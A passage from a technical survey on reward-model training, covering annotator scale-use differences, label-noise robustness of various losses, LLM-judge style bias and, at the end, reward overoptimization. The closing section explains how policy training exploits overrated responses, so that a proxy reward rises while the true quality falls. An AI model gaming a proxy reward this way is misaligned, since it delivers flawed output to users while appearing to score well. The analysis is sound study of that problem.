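The simplest differences are a shifted baseline, where one person grades everything higher or lower than others would, and a stretched or compressed range. *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) measured both in about 3,350 online survey workers. It used calibration questions, which have the same true answer for everyone, such as how dark a circle is on a scale from 0 to 100. Apart from random error, each person's answers were close to a linear transformation of everyone else's, so two numbers per person, a "shifter"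 and a "stretcher", described scale use well. About three fifths of the variation in scale use was common to all kinds of question.

When annotators use different ranges of the scale, the gap between their grades depends on the quality of what they grade. On calibration questions with an average answer near 70, many demographic groups gave nearly the same average, but on questions with an average near 55, their averages diverged. Subtracting a fixed number from all of a person's grades can't correct for a gap that varies in this way.

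Some people favor particular parts of the scale, such as the extremes or the midpoint. Survey researchers call these habits response styles. In *Overcoming scale usage heterogeneity* (2001), Rossi, Gilula and Allenby described respondents who use only the middle, upper end or lower end of a scale, and warned that these habits can bias correlations and regressions.

In the pilot phase of *IntelliAsk*, over 85% of ratings on a 1-to-5 scale were a 1 or a 5, so the researchers switched to yes-or-no labels. This split may reflect the questions as much as the annotators, who also wrote the paper. If most research questions are clearly thoughtful or shallow, the extreme ratings are accurate. Yes-or-no labels don't make annotators equally strict, because each person still decides how good a question must be to get a yes.

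Grades from AI judges can differ even more. *LLM Judges as Raters*, a 2026 audit of essay grading, found that two trained human raters differed in average severity by 0.7–1.0% of the score range, while AI judges differed by 15–33% on the same essays. On a Brazilian exam marked from 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human reference and the harshest averaged 189 below. The judges also compressed the scale, averaging 62 points above the human score on the weakest fifth of essays and 216 below on the strongest. A judge's correlation with human scores doesn't measure its severity, so a developer who selects judges by correlation and pools their grades may mix very different scales.

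### What each loss absorbs

The first annotator gave responses A and B grades of 4 and 3, the second gave them 3 and 2, and the third gave them 2 and 0. The differences are therefore 1, 1 and 2. Taking differences removes each annotator's tendency to grade high or low overall, but the third annotator's larger difference may come from a stronger preference for A or from a wider use of the scale.

| Loss | One person grades everything lower | One person uses a wider range |
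|---|---|---|
| Regression or classification on ratings | Lowers the scores of the responses that person graded | Pushes those scores toward the ends of the scale |
| Ordinal, shared thresholds | Lowers the scores, but each label's pull is at most 1 | Pushes the scores apart, with the same limit |
| Difference regression | Cancels | Enlarges the gaps |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | Cancels | No effect, except on ties |
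| Margin or scaled, from rating differences | Cancels | Gives that person's pairs a larger margin or weight |
| Ordinal, separate thresholds for each annotator | Shifts that person's thresholds | Moves that person's thresholds closer together |

The offset cancels only if the same person graded both responses. If a developer has only the third annotator's grade for A and the first annotator's grade for B, B looks better by 3 to 2, although all three annotators prefer A. Differences can also disappear at the ends of the scale. Because the scale stops at 0, an annotator who is two points harsher than average gives a 0 to both a response worth 2 and one worth 1.

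Separate thresholds for each annotator can account for both kinds of difference. Suppose A has a score of 2 and B a score of 0. The first annotator's boundary between grades 3 and 4 then lies between those two scores, as does the second annotator's boundary between grades 2 and 3. The third annotator has two boundaries there, one between grades 0 and 1 and another between grades 1 and 2. The same two scores therefore explain all six grades.

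Thresholds can also describe an annotator who avoids the middle of the scale. With thresholds at −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, the ordered logit predicts a 92% chance that the annotator will give a 0 or a 4 to a response with a score of 1.

### Mistaking the grader for the quality

Pooled regression ignores who gave each grade, so its target for each response is the response's quality plus the average offset of the people who graded it. If the developer assigns annotators at random, those offsets behave like random errors in the labels. They do more damage if the assignment depends on the content.

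Suppose coding answers and cooking answers are equally good and deserve a 3 on average. Half the annotators give them that average, but the other half are experts who grade two points lower. If the experts grade 80% of the coding answers and 20% of the cooking answers, the coding answers will average 1.4 and the cooking answers 2.6. A reward model that takes the prompt as input will learn this 1.2-point gap as a difference in quality, and collecting more data in the same way would reinforce the error.

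Like any offset between prompts, this error would harm filtering but not best-of-n. It could also change the order of responses within a prompt if different people grade different kinds of response, for example if a new team of annotators grades only the responses from a new model.

### Rescaling each annotator's grades

A common remedy is to standardize the grades before training. The developer subtracts each annotator's average grade and divides by the standard deviation of that annotator's grades:

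$$z = \frac{g - \bar g_j}{s_j}$$

Standardizing each annotator's grades removes both offset and stretch, but Benjamin and colleagues object that it treats real differences in what people are rating as differences in scale use. If one annotator graded only a strong model's answers and averaged 3.5, and another graded only a weak model's answers and averaged 1.5, standardizing gives both sets an average of 0. It is safest when annotators grade large random samples from the same pool. If each person gives just two different grades, the standardized values are always 1 and −1, so all three annotators would appear to prefer A to B equally strongly.

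Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonEdit*, used percentiles instead. Five trained raters graded 113,898 AI-written evaluations of edited images from 1 to 5 on three criteria. The researchers dropped one rater, who gave almost nothing but high grades. For each remaining rater $i$, they replaced a grade $x$ with the midpoint of the percentiles that the grade covers:

$$P_i'(x) = \frac{P_i(x-1) + P_i(x)}{2}$$

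Here $P_i(x)$ is the share of that rater's grades at or below $x$. Averaging these midpoints across raters gave a percentile, which the probit function converted to the matching point on a standard bell curve.

Suppose one rater gives 70% of items a grade below 4, 20% a 4 and 10% a 5. A 4 from this rater covers the 70th to 90th percentiles, with a midpoint of 80%. A more generous rater gives 20% of items a grade below 4, 30% a 4 and 50% a 5, so a 4 has a midpoint of 35%. If both give the same item a 4, the average of the two midpoints is 57.5% and the training target is about 0.19, slightly above the middle.

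This mapping handles uneven spacing as well as offset and stretch, but it assumes that quality follows a bell curve. It suited this dataset because the same raters graded every item, so differences between their distributions couldn't come from grading different items. Even so, the transformed grades agreed only slightly better across raters than raw or standardized grades. The mapping also discards the absolute level of the grades, so a response at the 90th percentile of a poor collection scores high even if it is poor.

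### Separate thresholds and common anchors

A developer can instead estimate scale use while training the reward model. *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses a Rasch model, a standard tool from educational testing, with one severity parameter per rater and thresholds that all raters share. For a response with score $r$, a simplified version is

$$\log\frac{P(g=k)}{P(g=k-1)} = r - s_j - \theta_k,$$

where $s_j$ is rater $j$'s severity. In that study of hate-speech ratings, every AI rater was less severe than the median human, which there means that it flagged content more readily. A single severity parameter absorbs a shifted baseline but not a stretched range.

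A developer could account for differences in how annotators use the scale by extending the ordinal loss of Afsharrad and colleagues, which learns one set of thresholds for everyone, to learn a separate set for each annotator. A dataset the size of HelpSteer2 would need about 4,000 thresholds for its roughly 1,000 annotators, with about 64 helpfulness ratings per person to fit them. Some thresholds would have no best value, because if an annotator never gives a 0, the loss keeps falling as that person's lowest threshold moves down. The developer would therefore need a penalty that pulls unusual thresholds toward the average.

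The annotators also need to grade some of the same kinds of response. If two groups grade entirely different kinds, the model can fit a gap in their grades with either different thresholds or different response quality.

Survey researchers use anchoring vignettes to make different people's answers comparable. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Mexican respondents reported less say than the Chinese respondents, although Mexicans had recently voted their ruling party out in a free election.

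The respondents also rated five fictional people on the same scale, ranging from a woman whose candidate was about to win to a man who couldn't vote and suffered in silence. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that man's. When King and colleagues measured each respondent's self-rating relative to that respondent's ratings of the fictional people, the order of the two countries reversed.

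With two vignettes, the simplest correction is

$$\text{corrected rating} = \frac{y - z_1}{z_2 - z_1},$$

where $y$ is the rating to correct and $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the same person's ratings of the lower and higher vignette. A developer could use two anchor responses that every annotator grades. Suppose the second annotator gives them a 2 and a 3, and the third gives them a 0 and a 2. After correction, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0 for both people, so the third annotator's larger gap was only a matter of scale use. If the third annotator had given the anchors a 1 and a 2, B would be worth −1, which suggests a genuinely lower opinion of B.

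The correction assumes that each person uses the scale the same way for the anchors as for everything else, and that everyone perceives the same level of quality in an anchor. *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research* reports encouraging evidence for the first assumption but substantial violations of the second, across both countries and social groups. Anchor responses would have the same weakness, because an annotator who dislikes long answers will give a long anchor a low grade, and the correction will wrongly count that taste as severity.

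Benjamin and colleagues avoid the problem by asking purely visual questions, such as how dark a circle is, because annotators' values don't affect their answers. But these questions capture only rating habits that carry over from one kind of judgment to another, and an annotator may rate essays harshly but not circles.

### Shrinking each annotator toward the average

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, keeps the reward model fixed and learns how each person converts its scores into ratings. The name stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage. For rater $j$ and response $i$, the model is

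$$g_{ji} = a_j\, r_i + b_j + \varepsilon_{ji},$$

where the slope $a_j$ captures a stretched or compressed range, the offset $b_j$ captures the baseline, and $\varepsilon_{ji}$ is random error. Raj first fits a separate line to each rater's grades by least squares. Since a line fitted to a handful of ratings is unreliable, he then moves each slope toward the population's:

$$\hat a_j^{\text{shrunk}} = \omega_j\,\hat a_j + (1-\omega_j)\,a_{\text{pop}}, \qquad \omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_j}$$

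Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true slopes across raters, and $V_j$ is the sampling variance of rater $j$'s estimate. Raj estimates $\tau^2$ by subtracting the average sampling variance from the variance of the fitted slopes, and handles the offsets the same way, using their own variances.

The data come from PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people from 75 countries rated responses from 0 to 100. The raters' offsets had a variance of about 116 (a standard deviation of nearly 11 points), and the random error had a standard deviation of 23.5 points. For a rater with six ratings, $V_j$ is about $23.5^2/6 = 92$ and the weight is 0.56. If the offset estimated from those ratings is 20 points above average, PEBS shrinks it to about 11. With 60 ratings, PEBS would shrink it only to about 18.5.

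Raj tested the method on 1,394 raters with at least six ratings each, predicting ratings that he had held out:

| Conversion of scores into ratings | Root-mean-square error, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 27.13 |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| A separate line, shrunk toward the average | 23.33 |

Shrinkage reduces the error by 8.58% compared with fitting one line for everyone. Most of this comes from the offsets, which alone reduce the error by 7.46%. The offsets' reduction appears even when Raj shuffles the reward model's scores, so it mainly reflects knowing how high each person usually rates. The gain drops to 5.88% when he holds out whole conversations, which is a harder test.

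PEBS made predictions worse for 28.1% of the raters, and it needs about five ratings per person before it beats the common line. Raj warns that PEBS pulls people with few ratings hardest toward the average, which is a concern if they belong mostly to underrepresented groups. Demographic corrections can't replace PEBS, because of six characteristics, including age, region and education, only gender had a detectable link with the offsets, and it explained less than 2% of their variation.

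The method also seems to work better with sliders than with coarse grades. It reduced the error by 9.66% on PluriHarms, where 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, but by only 0.47% on MultiPref, which uses five-point comparisons. Raj's formula for forecasting the gain had predicted about 18% on MultiPref. Raj attributes the miss to the formula's assumption that effects are normally distributed. A model with thresholds would be a more natural choice for five-point comparisons.

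PEBS greatly increased the error with some base models, but those tests didn't involve differences between people. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Raj treated its five attributes as five "raters". For reward models trained on coherence grades, the correction cut the coherence error by 42% with Phi-3-medium but increased it by 171% with Llama-3-8B and by 110% with Yi-1.5-34B. A 20% reduction with Mistral-Small-22B was too uncertain to count as an effect. The Llama and Yi models each gave nearly the same coherence score to every response. A slope fitted to scores that barely vary is unreliable, which may explain the increases, though Raj doesn't claim to have established the cause. With human raters, the method reduced the error for all three base models he tried, on both PRISM and PluriHarms.

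Raj also proves that PEBS can't change pair accuracy as long as every slope is positive. If $r_1 > r_2$ and $a_j > 0$, then

$$a_j r_1 + b_j > a_j r_2 + b_j,$$

so each person's corrected scores keep the original order, and best-of-n picks the same response. One of the 1,394 raters had a slightly negative slope, but pair accuracy was 68.34% with and without the correction. A reward model that has already mistaken harsh graders for bad answers will therefore rank just as badly after PEBS.

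Raj also tested policy training, which the correction can still affect because the slope $a_j$ changes the size of the reward gaps. For a policy trained on one person's corrected score, the correction has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $a_j$.

### A different scale or a different opinion

All these remedies risk erasing real disagreement. The third annotator may have given B a 0 after noticing a factual error that the others missed. In that case, treating the 0 as a harsh annotator's 2 would remove the most useful grade in the example.

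PEBS slopes have the same ambiguity. If a rater wants short answers and the reward model favors long ones, the rater's slope will be near zero even if they use the whole scale. The fitted line looks the same for a rater who agrees with the reward model but rates everything near 50.

The order of two annotators' grades can partly show whether they disagree or just use the scale differently. An annotator who only shifts or stretches the scale may give the same grade to two responses that differ in quality, but won't reverse their order. If two annotators rank the same responses in opposite orders, they either hold different opinions or have made random errors, and repeated ratings can help to tell which.

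Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found 683 cases in PRISM in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 19.9% of them, the ratings differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A fixed offset or slope for each annotator can't explain such differences, and a correction fitted to these ratings would mostly fit random variation.

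Survey respondents are also inconsistent. In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) report that about 25% give different answers when asked the same question twice, a rate researchers have found for at least 75 years. Ghafouri and colleagues think that many unstable ratings come from people who have no real preference. Jenke and King, using data from 59 surveys, blame neither missing preferences nor flawed questions. The disagreement matters to developers because averaging more ratings helps if people have stable preferences and report them with error, but not if they have no preference to recover.

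When two annotators' ratings differ, the stability of each one's ratings doesn't show whether they use the scale differently or hold different opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can rate consistently while judging different qualities. Detecting this requires other methods, such as interviewing annotators or checking whether groups that agree on most items disagree on particular ones.

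Repeated ratings show how long a correction is likely to last. In the survey by Benjamin and colleagues, only about half the variance in people's baselines persisted over seven weeks, compared with nearly 90% of the variance in their ranges. An offset estimated one month may therefore be inaccurate the next. This matters for PEBS because offsets account for most of its gain on PRISM.

Removing inconsistent annotators can bias the labels. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the other half, and filtering out highly inconsistent people reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators tend to judge more permissively. But the scale itself could explain part of the link, because someone who rates nearly every prompt between 90 and 100 has little room to be inconsistent.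 A consistency filter may therefore favor people who stay near the top of the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

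## How does label noise affect each loss?

Some labels are wrong. Annotators click the wrong button, get tired, or grade inconsistently from day to day, and software can corrupt the results. The damage depends on whether the errors cancel out over many labels and on how much each one changes the learned reward.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

| Error | Example | Effect with plenty of labels |
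|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | A tired annotator clicks any grade | Moves every average toward the middle of the scale |
| One-grade slip | A 3 becomes a 2 or a 4 | Very little, except at the ends of the scale |
| Reversed preference | An annotator mixes up A and B | Shrinks the reward gap |
| Error tied to a feature | Long answers get an extra grade | Raises the reward of long answers |

If a quarter of the ratings on a 0-to-4 scale are random, a response that would otherwise average 3.5 averages about 3.1, and one that would average 1 averages 1.25. The gap shrinks by a quarter, but the order stays the same. One-grade errors in both directions don't change averages near the middle of the scale, but they pull averages near the ends inward, because a 4 can only be misrated downward and a 0 only upward.

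For reversals, let $p$ be the share of annotators who prefer A and $\varepsilon$ the chance that a label ends up reversed. The share of recorded labels that favor A is

$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p,$$

which is above one half whenever $p$ is, as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half. If 90% of people prefer A and 20% of labels are reversed, 74% of the labels favor A. The best Bradley-Terry gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05, and A still wins.

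More data can't correct a labeling error tied to a feature of the answer. If annotators grade long answers one point too high, a long answer worth a 2 gets an average label of 3 and ranks above a short answer worth a 2.5. The error is as consistent as a real preference, so no one can detect it from the labels alone.

Reversals can also be hard to catch. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to compare pairs of AI responses. On a fifth of the trials, the next page showed them the response they had rejected and described it as their choice. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and some justified the choice with details from the response they had rejected. This suggests that asking annotators for explanations won't expose many of the reversals, though the experiment doesn't show how often real labels are reversed. Wu also mentions a software cause, a scoring bug in the widely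 used UltraFeedback dataset. Correcting it changed which response the ratings favored in nearly half of all examples.

### One reversed label under each loss

Under squared error, the magnitude of the gradient on a score is twice the error. If a response has a score of 4 and someone enters a 0 by mistake, the gradient has a magnitude of 8, four times that from an honest disagreement of one grade. A classification loss limits the gradient on each logit to a magnitude of 1, but mistaken labels can still shift the expected grade. With nine labels of 4 and one of 0, the expected grade and the regression score both fall to 3.6, while the median of the predicted distribution stays at 4.

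For comparisons, suppose A is the better response and the model scores it 2 points higher than B, but B is labeled "much better". The table shows how strongly that label reduces A's lead, and the best gap when the wrong label is combined with either nine correct labels of "much better" or three correct labels of "slightly better". The constants are the same as in earlier examples, and the thresholds stay fixed at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3.

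| Loss | Pull at a gap of 2 | Best gap against nine "much better" | Best gap against three "slightly better" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | −0.88 | 2.20 | 1.10 |
| Soft label (0.95 and 0.75) | −0.83 | 1.82 | 0.30 |
| Margin (3 and 1) | −0.99 | 5.08 | 1.71 |
| Scaled (3 and 1) | −2.64 | 2.20 | 0 |
| Ordered logit | −0.99 | 5.08 | 0.29 |
| All-threshold | −4.60 | 3.43 | 0 |
| Difference regression | −10 | 2.40 | 0 |

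The plain loss's pull never exceeds 1, and the scaled loss triples it here. The weights cancel when all the labels have the same strength, but not in the last column, where one incorrect "much better" label offsets three correct "slightly better" labels under the scaled loss, the all-threshold loss and difference regression. Using preference strength is therefore risky if annotators who get the direction wrong also tend to exaggerate.

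When each pair has only one label, a large model trained for many passes over the data may memorize the wrong labels, and a loss that limits the gradient from each pair only slows this down.

### What reversed labels do to a reward model

Wu also trained plain Bradley-Terry models on 160,800 human comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, after randomly reversing up to half of the labels. Reversing 10% lowered pair accuracy by 0.9 points. The average reward gap shrank much faster. It halved at about 16% reversed labels for a model with 86 million parameters and at about 33% for one with 2 billion.

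The formula for $p'$ predicts drops of roughly this size. Reversing 25% of the labels halves the best gap when people are almost evenly split, and reversing about 19% halves it when 90% of them agree. A developer who checks only pair accuracy could easily miss the smaller gap, even though it weakens the reward's influence in policy training.

The effect of noise also depends on which labels are wrong. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed what both models learned, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps did much less harm. Wu's explanation, that close pairs provide most of the learning signal, is only partly convincing. A correct label does produce a larger gradient on a close pair (0.5 at a gap of 0, against 0.12 at a gap of 2), but a reversed label produces a larger gradient on a pair with a large gap.

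Random errors can also make a reward model rely more on superficial features. In the smaller model, the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed. *PaTaRM* (2025) suggests the opposite effect for its own reward model, which reasons from written criteria. That model reached a higher peak score on RewardBench with 10–20% of labels reversed than with none. The paper attributes this to mild noise disrupting shortcuts, but doesn't test that explanation directly.

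With half the labels reversed, the Bradley-Terry model in the same paper fell to chance accuracy, while the new model stayed much more accurate. But at 50%, the labels contain no information about which response people prefer. The new model's remaining accuracy must have come from its base model or its written criteria, so the result is weak evidence of how well it learns from noisy labels.

The Bradley-Terry model already includes one kind of label noise, since it assumes that people often choose the worse of two responses that are close in quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 simulated labels from that model, and 33.6% of them differed from their noiseless versions. The paper's scaling trend still held, with a slightly looser fit, and the paper suggests that more comparisons would average out the noise.

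### Correcting for a known error rate

A developer who knows the error rate can build it into the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a correction for DPO that works equally well for a pairwise reward loss. If $\mathcal{L}(A,B)$ is the loss when the label says A is better, the corrected loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(A,B) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(B,A)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

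On average over the random reversals, this equals the loss on clean labels. The guide puts most real error rates between 5% and 20%.

For the plain Bradley-Terry loss, the pull works out as

$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon} - \sigma(\Delta),$$

which is the pull of a soft label with a "probability" above 1. At an error rate of 10%, that number is 1.125. The correction therefore does the opposite of a soft label: it widens gaps to make up for the shrinkage that reversals cause. It also makes each wrong label pull slightly harder, and for a pair with a single label the loss keeps falling without limit as the gap grows. Since random reversals shrink the gaps without changing their order, the correction is most useful to a developer who needs the gaps to be the right size.

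*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* takes another route. The 2025 paper uses symmetric losses, for which the loss on a label and the loss on its reverse always add up to the same constant $C$. One example is $\ell(\Delta) = \sigma(-\Delta)$. With random reversals, the expected loss is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-\Delta) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta) + \varepsilon C,$$

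so the same reward is best at every error rate below 50%, and the developer doesn't need to know the rate. In the earlier example, the reversed label's pull at a gap of 2 is only −0.10. The price is that correct labels pull just as weakly on pairs that the model ranks badly wrong, and the gap no longer shows what share of people prefer a response.

The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, errors that favor one position are equivalent to random reversals. For example, if some annotators carelessly click the first response, showing the responses in random order turns their bias into ordinary noise. Random ordering doesn't do this for a bias toward long answers, because an answer's length doesn't depend on its position.

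### One-grade slips and random grades

Afsharrad and colleagues tested how noise in graded comparisons affects their symmetric ordered logit loss by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HelpSteer2. They corrupted 25% to 100% of the training labels in one of two ways. A "systematic shift" moved a label one grade up or down with equal probability, and random replacement drew a new grade from the seven on the scale. The table shows the average benchmark scores.

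| Share of labels changed | RewardBench, shifted | RewardBench, random | RM-Bench, shifted | RM-Bench, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3 | 84.3 | 65.4 | 65.4 |
| 25% | 82.8 | 80.4 | 67.3 | 65.5 |
| 50% | 82.9 | 75.7 | 66.9 | 62.9 |
| 75% | 80.8 | 72.2 | 65.5 | 59.7 |
| 100% | 84.6 | 53.2 | 64.7 | 45.2 |

The shifts did little harm, but they are a mild form of noise. A shift can turn "slightly better" into a tie or "better" but never reverse a preference. Labels at +3 or −3 stay unchanged half the time because the scale has no further grade.

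The shifts went up and down equally often, so there was no consistent bias for the learned thresholds to absorb. Afsharrad and colleagues nonetheless describe the shifts as a model of annotators who consistently misjudge the strength of a preference, and credit the thresholds with absorbing that bias. A better test of systematic bias would exaggerate every preference by one grade, or only those of some annotators.

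Random replacement is more damaging. With 25% of labels replaced, the score matched the clean baseline on RM-Bench but fell by 3.9 points on RewardBench, although Afsharrad and colleagues write that performance at 25% matches the baseline. The model still learned a good deal with half the labels replaced, which is easier to understand from the number of preferences reversed. A random grade points the wrong way three times out of seven, so replacing 25% of clear preferences reverses only about 11% of them, and replacing 50% reverses about 21%.

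Label noise reduced accuracy most on the hardest pairs. With 75% of the labels replaced, accuracy on RewardBench's Chat-Hard category fell from 72.8% to 54.8%, close to chance, while accuracy on the easier Chat category fell only from 94.1% to 87.2%.

Afsharrad and colleagues didn't test any other loss under the same noise. Plain Bradley-Terry might have performed as well under the shifts, since most of them leave the direction of a preference unchanged. The experiment shows that one ordinal loss tolerates moderate noise, but it gives no reason to prefer that loss for noisy data.

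### Noisy ratings and comparisons in control tasks

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) added noise to several kinds of simulated feedback, including ratings from 1 to 10 and plain comparisons. They trained reward models on the ratings with squared error and on the comparisons with Bradley-Terry, then used the rewards to train agents such as simulated walking robots.

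To keep the noise comparable between ratings and comparisons, they added it to the underlying values. They drew each noisy rating from a bell curve centered on the true rating and cut off at the ends of the scale. At a noise level of 0.5, a true 10 becomes about 6.6 on average and a true 1 about 4.4, so the ratings are compressed as well as scattered. For comparisons, they added noise to the returns of the two clips and reversed the preference if this changed which return was higher, which mostly affects pairs with similar returns.

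As the noise increased, the rewards learned from ratings and from comparisons both became less correlated with the true reward. Descriptive feedback, which gives an average value to a group of similar situations and actions, was more stable. Ratings and descriptive feedback both used squared error, so the loss alone can't explain why ratings were so sensitive to noise.

The agents often performed well even when the reward models were much less accurate, and moderate noise sometimes improved their results. Metz and colleagues suggest that the noise works like label smoothing by making the model focus on clear differences. With only three runs per noise level, some of the improvements may be due to chance. The experiment also changes the label and the loss together, so it can't show whether squared error or Bradley-Terry is more robust to the same wrong labels.

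### When an irrelevant feature changes the label

Errors tied to a feature can depend on how the developer asks for a judgment. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this with four open language models as judges. They recorded which of two responses each judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing response to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its facts, and asked the judges again.

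The rewriting changed about 35% of the judges' direct comparisons, but only 9% of the preferences implied by their separate ratings. The gap was similar for all three features and for both small and large judges. In a second dataset, code could check whether a response followed its formatting instructions. When a response broke one or two of three instructions but sounded assertive, the judges' comparisons became much less accurate, while their ratings stayed about as accurate as before.

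This is not evidence for regression over Bradley-Terry, because the judge makes the error before training begins and any loss will learn it. If a judge picks the more assertive of two equally good responses 70% of the time, Bradley-Terry training adds 0.85 to the assertive response's reward relative to the other's. If the judge's ratings favor assertive responses by half a grade, regression adds half a grade. Subtracting one response's rating from the other's doesn't remove the bias, because the bias raises only the assertive response's rating, not both. A developer worried about this bias could collect ratings and still train on their differences with a pairwise loss.

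The loss can limit the damage from a judge's style bias if style mostly decides close calls and the labels mark those calls as close. Suppose the judge always prefers the assertive response, but only slightly. The plain loss keeps widening the reward gap between the two responses, while the gap stops growing at 1.10 with a soft label of 0.75 and at 1 with difference regression.

Ratings change less often than comparisons partly because they register fewer differences of any kind. On pairs that followed their instructions equally well, where a tie is correct, the judges' ratings tied in 85–93% of cases, but their comparisons tied in only 2–7%. Tripathi and colleagues acknowledge that the same tendency would hide small real differences. Their test with broken instructions shows that ratings can detect a clear failure, but not whether they can detect a slightly better explanation.

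### Do people show the same pattern?

The evidence from human annotators is weaker. Human ratings and comparisons of the same responses often disagree, mostly because either the ratings or the comparison gives a tie. Bansal and colleagues found that these disagreements occur mainly on pairs of similar quality, where annotators also disagree more with each other's comparisons. This looks more like ordinary noise on close pairs than a bias in one method.

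They also checked whether people preferred longer responses when comparing them, and found no noticeable difference in average length between winners and losers. The responses had at most 128 tokens, so the result may not hold for longer ones. They didn't add irrelevant features to the responses, as Tripathi and colleagues did, so their data can't show whether people's comparisons are easier to sway than their ratings.

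Annotators may pay attention to different things when they compare responses than when they rate them separately. In one of Bansal and colleagues' examples, people who compared two responses liked the denser one and found the other dull, while people who rated them separately marked the dense one down. The paper's abstract describes the opposite case, in which annotators rated denser responses higher but preferred accurate ones in comparisons, so neither method is clearly the biased one.

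The difference can carry over into the reward model. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the chosen responses with a reference model's, the rating-trained model raised the win rate from 33.9% to 39.2%, and the comparison-trained model raised it to 45.1%. When people rated the responses instead, the gains were 5.0 and 4.3 points, respectively. The two reward models used different losses, but the mismatch remained when the researchers converted the ratings into pairs, which suggests that the labels caused it.

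Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, combine the two methods. Their procedure starts mainly with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings to identify roughly which items are good, then relies more on comparisons to rank the best ones. It beat the few existing alternatives in simulations. With AI judges, though, it would use comparisons where style is most likely to decide the result, so a developer would first need to check how often a change of tone alone reverses the judge's choice.

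## Which losses make a reward model easier to exploit?

Policy training makes high-scoring responses more likely, so it magnifies the reward model's errors that raise a score and hides the ones that lower it. A reward model should therefore be harder to exploit if its loss keeps scores within the grading scale or penalizes reward gaps that grow too wide. The evidence for this is thin, because the policy tests so far change the labels, the base model or the size of the rewards along with the loss.

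Such tests usually track a proxy reward, which is the learned score that training maximizes, and a gold reward, which is a more trusted score, often from a larger reward model. Overoptimization is the stage when the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward stalls or falls.

### How one overrated response takes over

With a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and a prompt has only two possible responses, a good one with a starting probability of 99% and a score of 4, and a flawed one with a starting probability of 1%. If the flawed response also scores 4, it stays at 1%. If it scores 9, its probability becomes

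$$\frac{0.01\,e^{9}}{0.01\,e^{9} + 0.99\,e^{4}} \approx 0.60.$$

Underrating a response by the same amount does almost no harm. If a good response starts at 1% probability and the reward model underrates it by five points, the policy almost stops producing it but still has many other good answers.

Rare large errors and frequent small ones can produce the same mean squared error. A reward model that overrates 1% of responses by five points and scores the rest perfectly has a mean squared error of 0.25, as does one that is half a point off on every response. With $\beta = 1$, the half-point errors distort the odds between two responses by a factor of at most 2.7, while a five-point error distorts the odds between an overrated response and a correctly scored one by a factor of 148.

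A slightly larger example shows how overoptimization begins. Ordinary responses make up 89% of the starting policy's output and deserve a 2. Good ones make up 10% and deserve a 4, and flawed ones make up 1% and deserve a 0. The reward model scores the first two kinds correctly but gives flawed responses a 5. The last column shows the results if the reward model can't score anything above 4.

| $\beta$ | KL divergence, no cap | Proxy reward, no cap | Gold reward, no cap | Gold reward, capped at 4 |
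|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0 | 2.23 | 2.18 | 2.18 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 2.56 | 2.38 | 2.41 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 3.14 | 2.59 | 2.78 |
| 0.5 | 2.09 | 4.22 | 2.27 | 3.43 |
| 0.25 | 3.81 | 4.84 | 0.62 | 3.63 |

As the penalty weakens, the policy at first gains more from good responses than it loses to flawed ones. But at $\beta = 0.25$, flawed responses make up 84% of its output. With the cap, flawed responses score the same as good ones and never make up more than one eleventh of the output.

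### What a cap costs

The expected grade from a classification head can't leave the grading scale, but how much this cap protects against exploitation depends on $\beta$. If all scores lie within a range of width $W$, the best policy can multiply a response's starting probability by at most $e^{W/\beta}$. On a 0-to-4 scale, that factor is about 55 with $\beta = 1$ and about $10^{17}$ with $\beta = 0.1$. In the example with two responses, suppose the good one scores 3.5 and the flawed one scores 4, the highest possible. With $\beta = 0.1$, the flawed response again rises from 1% to 60%.

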